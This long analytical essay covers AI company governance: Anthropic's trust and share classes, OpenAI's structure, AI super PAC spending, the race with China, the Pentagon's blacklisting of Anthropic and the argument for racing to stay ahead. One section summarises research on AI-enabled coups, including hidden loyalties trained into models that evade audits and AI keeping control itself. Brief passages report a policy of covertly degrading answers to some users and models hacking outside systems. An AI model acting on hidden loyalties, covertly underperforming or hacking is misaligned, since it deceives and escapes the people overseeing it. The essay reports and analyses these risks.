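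Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to counter this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was one of the first trustees overseeing Anthropic, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Outsiders can't easily tell how well any of this works because, as Aprill pointed out, the company doesn't have to publish much about it.

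Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding mission might have undone OpenAI's new structure. He sought $150 billion, but a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict settled Musk's dispute with his former partners, but not whether the new structure protects the public. The two attorneys general are mainly responsible for seeing that OpenAI keeps to their conditions.

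### Anthropic's trust and its founders

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic explained why it had chosen an unusual structure. It thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, and that being a public benefit corporation would not be enough to deal with them, because the public cannot hold directors to account if they neglect its interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public purpose.

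Public benefit corporation status gives directors useful freedom. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. But they also decide for themselves what counts as a public benefit, which is much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly".

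Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects most of the company's directors, to give them a reason to use this freedom. The company added special shares for its founders when it went public. It now has five classes of shares, according to Anthropic and Lichtenberg.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
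| F, a single share | A company that the seven founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

Outside shareholders have very little formal power at Anthropic. The prospectus warns that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' share was meant to help insulate them from shareholder pressure. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that share. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes follow those of the Class A holders, and it disappears once their joint company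 has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. Investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would affect the founders through their own wealth, their employees' pay and the cost of raising more money.

The trust has a majority on the board, but it is somewhat fragile. One of its four seats needs further approval from outside the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes another problem. A director chosen by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. For those months, at least, the trust did not control the board, because only three of the six remaining directors were from the trust and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

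The trustees appoint their own successors for renewable one-year terms. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Only one of the five original trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, still serves. The other current trustees are a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers this group a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a task was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

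The 2023 design also allows large enough majorities of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without its consent. Anthropic called these provisions a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the employees may be able to get their way by voting, rather than by threatening to leave as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. Their votes could protect safety if the founders wanted to weaken the trust and the staff refused. They would offer much less protection if founders and staff, whose wealth is tied to the same shares, agreed that the trustees were being too cautious.

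Outsiders would struggle to defend the trust in court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. At the first day's closing price, that stake would cost more than $100 billion.

For an ordinary release, Anthropic's safety policy leaves the final judgement on risk to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the company's risk report. This adds a check where competition is most likely to distort judgement. Its value depends on whether managers admit they are relying on that argument and whether directors and trustees ever refuse approval.

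Sharma proposes testing all such safeguards against a missed revenue target. Before approving a launch, a board would ask its finance chief to work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay. It would also decide in advance who could override a pause. Anthropic could afford the delay, since even losing an entire quarter's revenue, $16.8 billion, would use up only about 14% of what it kept from the offering. It is less clear who at Anthropic would insist on a delay if Amodei and the other founders opposed it.

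### A promise to share extreme profits

All these structures change who makes the decisions, whereas the windfall clause, proposed by researchers at Oxford in 2020, would change how much a developer stands to gain. The developer promises in advance to give away a large part of any profits so large that only a transformative technology could produce them, for example annual profits above 1% of world output, currently more than $1 trillion. Anthropic's operating profit is running at about $7 billion, so the promise would cost it nothing today, and a company may find it easier to sign while the windfall is still hypothetical.

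*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* takes Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI and adds a windfall clause, a promise by firms to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. In this model, firms benefit from joining the clause in a wide range of cases, and they join more often when the race is more dangerous.

In this model, promising to give away part of the prize makes disaster less likely only if the teams care about where the money goes. In the original version, two teams with a capability gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 faced a 70% chance of disaster. If both promise half the prize to the same good causes but care nothing for those causes, that chance doesn't change. The prize is half as big, but losing is still worth nothing, so the runner-up takes the same risks. If each team values a dollar given away at 50 cents, the runner-up gets something from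 a safe victory by its rival. The leader can then raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.45 without losing its place, and the chance of disaster falls to 55%. If the teams value the causes as much as their own profits, it falls to 40%.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their shares, which leaves them less to gain personally from a higher share price. But a founder with ambitious plans for the donated money has as much reason to want a high price as one who means to keep it. Giving money away reduces the pressure to race only if the giver also gains when another company wins, so the pledge would do more to slow a race if leaders at rival companies had made similar promises to causes they all cared about.

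A windfall clause also has to remain in force until the windfall arrives. OpenAI's profit cap was a similar promise, and OpenAI replaced it after six years, long before most investors could have reached it. A company rich enough to owe a trillion dollars might also be too powerful for anyone to force it to pay.

### The case for taking the money

Anthropic defends its commercial success by arguing that effective safety research requires frontier models, which are expensive, and that a company has to be commercially viable before others will follow its example. When it announced an earlier funding round at a valuation of $183 billion, it promised that the investment would "deepen our safety research". In the same sentence, it also promised to meet growing demand and expand abroad, without giving a figure for any of the three.

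The sums could nonetheless be very large. One per cent of what Anthropic kept from its offering would be $1.17 billion. It has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $82 billion at the first close, into a fund for public benefit. At the same price, the founders' pledges come to about $130 billion. Charities working on AI safety have never had close to this much to spend. A small part of it could pay for research that makes everyone's models safer, including those of companies that spend little on safety. But the fund and the founders' charities will be worth more if Anthropic grows quickly, and researchers who hope for their grants may hesitate to recommend that it slow down.

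A rich company also has more to lose. If a start-up worth $10 billion added one percentage point to the risk of the $100 trillion disaster, its owners would lose only $100 million on average, compared with $17.5 billion for the owners of a company worth $1.75 trillion. The richer company is therefore much more careful when the possible gain is the same for both. But gains from speed tend to grow with the company. If moving early increases the value of either company by about 2.9%, the start-up gains about $286 million and the larger company $50 billion. Both gains exceed the average losses, so both sets of owners should accept the risk, and greater wealth doesn't make the larger company more careful.

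Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Even if some did, Anthropic declared a duty to humanity and still raised more in its share sale than any company before it. That helps the defence, because it suggests that safeguards on paper need not keep a developer from raising money. But investors may have accepted the safeguards because they didn't expect them to cost much.

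Sceptics suspect that even calls for restraint are partly about money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. A company with Anthropic's spending commitments could profit from a rule that let everyone spend less. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus rules out pacing unless the whole industry does it. A conscientious company in a stag hunt would make the same decision as one protecting its share price. However, Anthropic intends to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

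## How AI companies gain political power, and how governments press them

If Anthropic will slow down only when the whole industry does, its pace depends heavily on whether governments make the industry slow down. AI companies can affect that decision by spending money on politics, supplying things the state badly wants, and controlling systems that may one day do the work of soldiers and officials. Governments have power over the companies too, and in 2026 the Pentagon used it against Anthropic.

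### Spending on the 2026 midterms

Lobbyists try to persuade lawmakers and officials directly. AI companies have an advantage in lobbying because they understand the technology better than almost anyone in government. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who want to regulate AI seek expertise from the firms they would regulate.

Companies and their owners can also spend money on elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz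 gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

An opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic is its main funder, according to Citation Needed, which tracks the technology industry's political spending. In February Anthropic announced $20 million for a related non-profit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", WYSU (2026) reported. Amodei gave $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave the non-profit millions of dollars on condition that none of the money went to elections. Such a condition restricts a group less than it seems to, because the group can spend more of its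 other donors' money on elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The table combines Stan's figures with those in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Contest | What the AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
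| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, depending on the count | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
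| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Bores was a target because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that such spending aims to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent about two fifths of their primary money on this contest.

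Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Backing near-certain winners earns some goodwill and produces an impressive win rate. The clearest example in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future's organisers modelled their own. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

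These results are weaker evidence about the power of money than either side might like. Democrats took Senate seats that year in Ohio, Texas, Maine and Kansas as well as South Carolina, so Graham might have lost regardless of who paid for her advertisements. The money may even have hurt her. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their communities. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

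But a super PAC can succeed without winning an election if a legislator sees $8 million spent attacking Bores and decides not to propose an AI bill. We can't tell from election results how often that happened. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides also put money into state contests. The threat might work better there because campaigns are cheaper. Voters may not always know who is paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays Sledge's finding that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

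### Whose interests the rules would serve

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, at the expense of start-ups. Horowitz has long made a similar complaint about large technology companies, which can afford to comply with rules that small companies can't.

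The writer Cory Doctorow, who campaigns against technology monopolies, argues that a handful of dominant firms can agree on what they want from a regulator and pay to get it, while hundreds of competing firms could not. He also thinks warnings about superintelligence advertise the products by making them sound more powerful than they are. Doctorow would break up the dominant firms, whereas Sacks and Horowitz mostly want fewer rules.

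Anthropic replies that the rules it supports would bind Anthropic and spare small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, far more than any ordinary start-up earns.

That is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but a rule that binds a company can still help it. If compliance cost every developer above the threshold $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a developer just over the threshold would pay almost 10%. Anthropic could gain from such a rule even if it sincerely believed in it.

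The accusers have interests too. A federal law weaker than the state laws it overrides would suit Leading the Future's donors, and if they shaped it, that would also be regulatory capture. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has almost the opposite complaint to Sacks's. He told Axios that AI companies had stalled binding regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

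Knowing whether a company still supports a rule that burdens it more than its rivals would help distinguish conviction from regulatory capture. Drafts and lobbying records could show whether the company sought or fought exemptions for small developers, and whether it wanted inspectors with real powers or only a duty to publish documents. It would also count in the company's favour if it kept supporting a rule after its market position changed, or accepted the burden before anyone forced it to.

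On that last test, Anthropic's plan to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals counts in its favour, but one of its policies counts against it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the AI entrepreneur Konwinski describes how the policy allowed Anthropic to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected. Konwinski takes the dangers of AI seriously, but he doesn't think a few companies should decide who may work on the most advanced systems. He would rather give independent researchers enough money and computing power to study those systems in the open.

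### Does rivalry with China require speed?

AI companies also have influence because the government wants what they make. The Trump administration has bet its economic platform on AI, Rouhandeh writes, and its plan for the industry is titled "Winning the Race". Vice President JD Vance has warned that an American pause could leave the country subject to Chinese AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Industry lobbyists also cited the rivalry with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. This argument is useful to the companies because they can accuse any official who slows them down of helping China.

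Law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of an AI race in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They first argue that it has no finish line. The United States won the space race by putting people on the Moon, but neither it nor its rival can finish developing AI. A lead brings a temporary advantage, which a country could make permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson say that officials who mean this by "winning" should tell the public.

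Their second argument is that knowledge leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model. China can also use spies, and competitors can train their models on a leader's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has documented three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose.

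In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States accepts a 10% risk from its own superintelligence to avoid a 20% risk of a Chinese one. That makes sense only if racing removes more than half of the Chinese risk. If leaked American discoveries help China, so that racing cuts the Chinese risk only from 20% to 12%, the total risk rises to about 22%.

When a rival starts work also matters. If DeepSeek changed direction because OpenAI released o1, an extra month of testing before the release would have delayed DeepSeek too, and OpenAI might not have lost any of its lead. This argument fails if the rival makes the discovery independently.

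Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking for decades, because those industries depend on factories and on skills that are hard to copy. AI also depends partly on chips, so an American lead might survive the leaks. But to the extent that the lead depends on chips, the United States can keep it without rushing its safety tests.

Arbel and Tokson's argument is weaker on recursive self-improvement, which might make a lead of a few months grow instead of shrink. They expect diminishing returns, with chips and electricity setting the limits, and they cite scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add computing power. But those laws are little help in predicting how quickly AI systems might find better methods, so a short lead could turn out to matter a great deal.

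Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a competition exists and that a lead is worth having, but they refute fairly well the claim that the United States must go as fast as possible because the first to arrive wins for good. Their argument may not be enough to stop the race, because Washington could accept every point and still worry that Beijing did not. Each government sees the other's spending as a threat and spends more in response, a pattern international relations scholars call the security dilemma.

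### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

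Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) traces the dispute through the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The Pentagon then cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal category for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. Hours later, Axios reported, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics noted that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans.

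Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The Pentagon had other grounds besides the refusal. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change how Claude behaves, and described an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the use of its technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic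 suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and said it had no remote "kill switch".

Hegseth had used two laws, so two courts heard the case, and they reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety and blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

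On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader law from 2018. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a kill switch, Anthropic's training shapes what each new version of Claude will do, and the military can't keep using an old version forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering sabotage and deception, not a supplier's open insistence on its own terms. Appeals could take years.

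Anthropic says that the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That figure is hard to check, but the contract itself was worth only about 1.2% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's order to contractors threatened far more revenue, because it applied to companies that used Claude for purposes unrelated to the military. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store in the days after the refusal, and in November investors bought Anthropic's shares in record amounts. So the company could afford its refusal, at least once a court had blocked the most damaging order. A supplier that relied mainly on government contracts might have gone out of business before the court ruled.

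Hegseth met Amodei on the same day that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Within one week, the company dropped one commitment and defended another. Anthropic could have lost its place in the race if it had paused for long, whereas refusing the Pentagon lost it one customer and, as it turned out, won it others. This does not make the refusal insincere, because Anthropic took a serious risk when nobody knew how far the government would go.

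The refusal kept Claude out of the uses that Anthropic objected to, but it could not stop the military from using another company's model for them. How much one company achieves by refusing depends on how good the replacement is, how long the switch takes and what terms the replacement's maker insists on. The 180-day deadline suggests that the Pentagon could not switch immediately. But OpenAI's quick agreement meant that Hegseth did not have to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and having no advanced AI on classified networks.

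If OpenAI had insisted on the same two prohibitions, Hegseth would have had to bargain or find a third supplier. But Anthropic's refusal gave OpenAI more to gain by agreeing. The designation also makes a second refusal riskier than the first. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated too.

Anthropic's position is also open to a democratic objection. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a military practice, but neither chooses Anthropic's chief executive. The appeals court took seriously the risk that a model with too many restrictions might shut down mid-operation. But a supplier that states its limits before signing a contract is not overruling the government, which can still buy elsewhere. Declining to sell is therefore easier for Anthropic to defend than trying to decide how officers use something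 they have already bought.

### AI that could replace the people who refuse

Refusals much smaller than Anthropic's can also limit a government's power. A president who orders an illegal crackdown needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to process the paperwork, and enough of them may refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk.

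The argument concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which such systems could help a small group:

- Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal to them personally, instead of to the law or the institution.
- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and other people might rely on the model for years before it acted on that loyalty.
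- A few insiders could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves and use them to gain power step by step.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways AI could be used to seize power. Plotters could subvert an existing army that relies on AI, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle courts and other checks on their power. The last route needs the least new hardware, since an elected leader already commands the police and the civil service.

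The argument has several weak points. A plotter with expert AI advice still needs people or machines that can use force, and factories take time to build machines. A loyalty hidden in an AI system has to survive further training and go undetected in every audit. The plotter also has to trust the AI. If developers cannot reliably give models good values, they may not be able to make them reliably loyal to a dictator either, and a system capable of seizing a country for someone might keep control itself. That risk could discourage a careful plotter, though it would not stop someone reckless enough to ignore it.

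Most importantly, other people may have AI that is nearly as good. Frontier developers are close together at present, so a government under attack could use a rival's models to defend itself. Davidson and colleagues' concern about exclusive access therefore becomes much more pressing if one developer gets far ahead, and automated AI research could produce such a lead. Competition makes an accident more likely, but it also makes it harder for one company's leaders to hold a decisive advantage, a benefit that the racing models leave out. Merging the leading projects would make such an advantage easier to hold.

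To guard against coups, Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several outside parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier developers more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The Pentagon dispute shows a problem with the last proposal. A government with several suppliers is safer from a company that has hidden something in its model, but it can also replace any company that refuses an order. More suppliers would therefore protect the state from its contractors but do little to protect citizens from the state. Protecting citizens would require some limits that the suppliers share or the law sets. The two limits Anthropic wanted, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, are obvious candidates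 because both concern work that governments have until now had to ask people to do.

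## The argument that a careful developer must stay ahead

If advanced AI could give a small group that much power, anyone who distrusts the other contenders has a reason to get there first. Anthropic has set out the fullest version of this reasoning, and it's mainly about accidents and misuse:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it.
2. Whoever leads shapes the industry's norms, government policy and safety research.
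3. We are more careful than the others.
4. So the total risk is lower if we lead.

A passage attributed to Anthropic, which the Hacker News user kouteiheika quoted in December 2025, calls the company's position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Amodei defended the same strategy in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. He wrote that a company can raise the industry's standards far more effectively from the frontier, according to the text of the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One of Calvin's complaints was about an earlier Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

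Other founders have reasoned the same way. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and both he and Amodei have said that democracies should build it before authoritarian states do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the national version of the argument the "Race-to-Safe-First Thesis" and rejects it, arguing that racing without safety infrastructure ends up favouring the least scrupulous.

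### How well the premises hold up

AI is almost certainly coming anyway, in the sense that several rich companies would carry on if one of them left. But that doesn't settle how soon it comes, and it treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed. In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman both thought development needed to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules, according to Fortune (2026). Rivals may not act on what they say, but a company that says it must hurry because of them should at least explain why it doesn't believe them.

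Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research needs frontier models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how both change as models grow. These are good reasons to have models near the frontier but much weaker reasons to lead, since a company a few months behind can study nearly everything the leader can. Anthropic once acted on this distinction when it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to release it only after the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

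Political influence doesn't require first place either. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that six companies, including Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House accord of September 2026. Leading probably brings extra influence, but a leader can use it for its own benefit. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought Anthropic and OpenAI were both trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

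It is harder to judge whether Anthropic is the more careful company. Amodei's reply lists things that cost Anthropic money, including strong filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list includes heavy spending on automated AI research and a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later backed away from that letter. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of this better but stood by its overall record.

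OpenAI's record is mixed too. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its public listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On this evidence Anthropic may well be the more careful of the two, but how much more careful is unknown. The argument also depends on how much more careful it would be at the end of a close race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive lead could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners.

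### How much acceleration the argument can bear

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without some arithmetic. A careful company lowers the risk when it wins, but by competing it also makes the race faster, which raises the risk whoever wins. Joining the race reduces total risk only if

(chance that the careful company wins) × (drop in risk when it does) > (extra risk from a faster race).

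Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a less careful developer wins and 20% if a careful one does, and the careful developer would have a 40% chance of winning. Its entry then removes 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that each month sooner that AI arrives adds one point. The total risk falls from 30% to 29% if the careful developer's entry speeds things up by three months, but rises to 31% if it speeds things up by five.

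These inputs are invented, but the break-even point is sensitive to all of them.

| Change to the example | Longest speed-up that doesn't raise the risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| The careful company is only 5 points safer | 2 months |
| Its example also makes every rival 2 points safer | 5.2 months |
| It is already in the race, and pushes its chance of winning from 25% to 40% | 1.5 months |

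Amodei's "race to the top" belongs in the third row, and if it works, it helps the argument a good deal. The last row is closer to the decision Anthropic faces now. Anthropic entered the race years ago, so it now has to justify each further push towards the front. It would take much less acceleration to make a push unjustified than it would have taken to make the original entry unjustified.

Nobody knows the real speed-up to within a couple of months. Even defining it would be hard, because it includes how rivals respond.

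### A rival that will race whatever happens

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum concentrate on that response. They write mainly about states, but most of their reasoning also applies to companies. They begin with the kind of prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

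They then correct two of the numbers. The score for racing together falls from 2 to 1, because a race increases dangers that technical safety work cannot remove, such as misuse of an obedient AI or a preventive war by the losing side. Laws and treaties also take time that a race doesn't allow. And much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that can't stop work on a dangerous model without falling behind. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

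The score for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance. The other side could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that train it.

| Our score | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 1 |

On these numbers, racing and restraint now score the same if the rival holds back, but racing still scores better if the rival races. So restraint is better only if it makes the rival less likely to race. If our racing would make the rival certain to race, restraint is better only when it brings that chance below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers not to put much weight on the exact scores, and they note that extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance. If both sides racing scored less than 0, restraint would be better even against a rival that races.

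The strongest answer to critics of racing is that some rivals will race no matter what. If so, most of the danger exists anyway, and one more racer adds little to it while reducing the chance that the wrong side wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* supports this formally by showing that once someone is sure to deploy, a catastrophe that both sides would suffer no longer affects the choice of whether to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do against a rival that is certain to race, but they reply that no rival is, and that treating one as certain to race could make it so. As evidence, they cited the small sums that governments were investing in 2025 and the free movement of staff between companies and countries.

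That reply is more convincing about governments in 2025 than about AI companies in late 2026, which are obviously competing hard. A company told to stop while its rivals continue can fairly give the strongest answer. That answer is less convincing from a company asked to slow down only if its rivals do, because the company gives up little by agreeing if they refuse.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. Three months later, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026, revised 1 December), he explained how he thinks the stay-ahead argument affects people who believe it.

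He considers Anthropic's founding premise sincere and its staff unusually altruistic, and sees part of the problem there. People who think their company is the most likely to do good can come to see keeping it ahead as a kindness to the world, even when that means compromising on safety. He was disturbed by how strong a reason Anthropic seemed to need before it would risk falling behind. He says the company first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Outsiders can check part of this. In 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress, whereas its 2026 prospectus puts recursive self-improvement at the centre of its plans.

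Zarkesh's most original point is that Anthropic has a reason to go on distrusting its rivals, because it uses that distrust to justify its speed. This makes good news about OpenAI awkward. In November OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", but allowed that OpenAI may expect to benefit commercially from a slowdown based on that measure. The release can be both a peace offering and a commercial tactic, but someone whose own work depends on OpenAI being untrustworthy will find it easier to see only the tactic.

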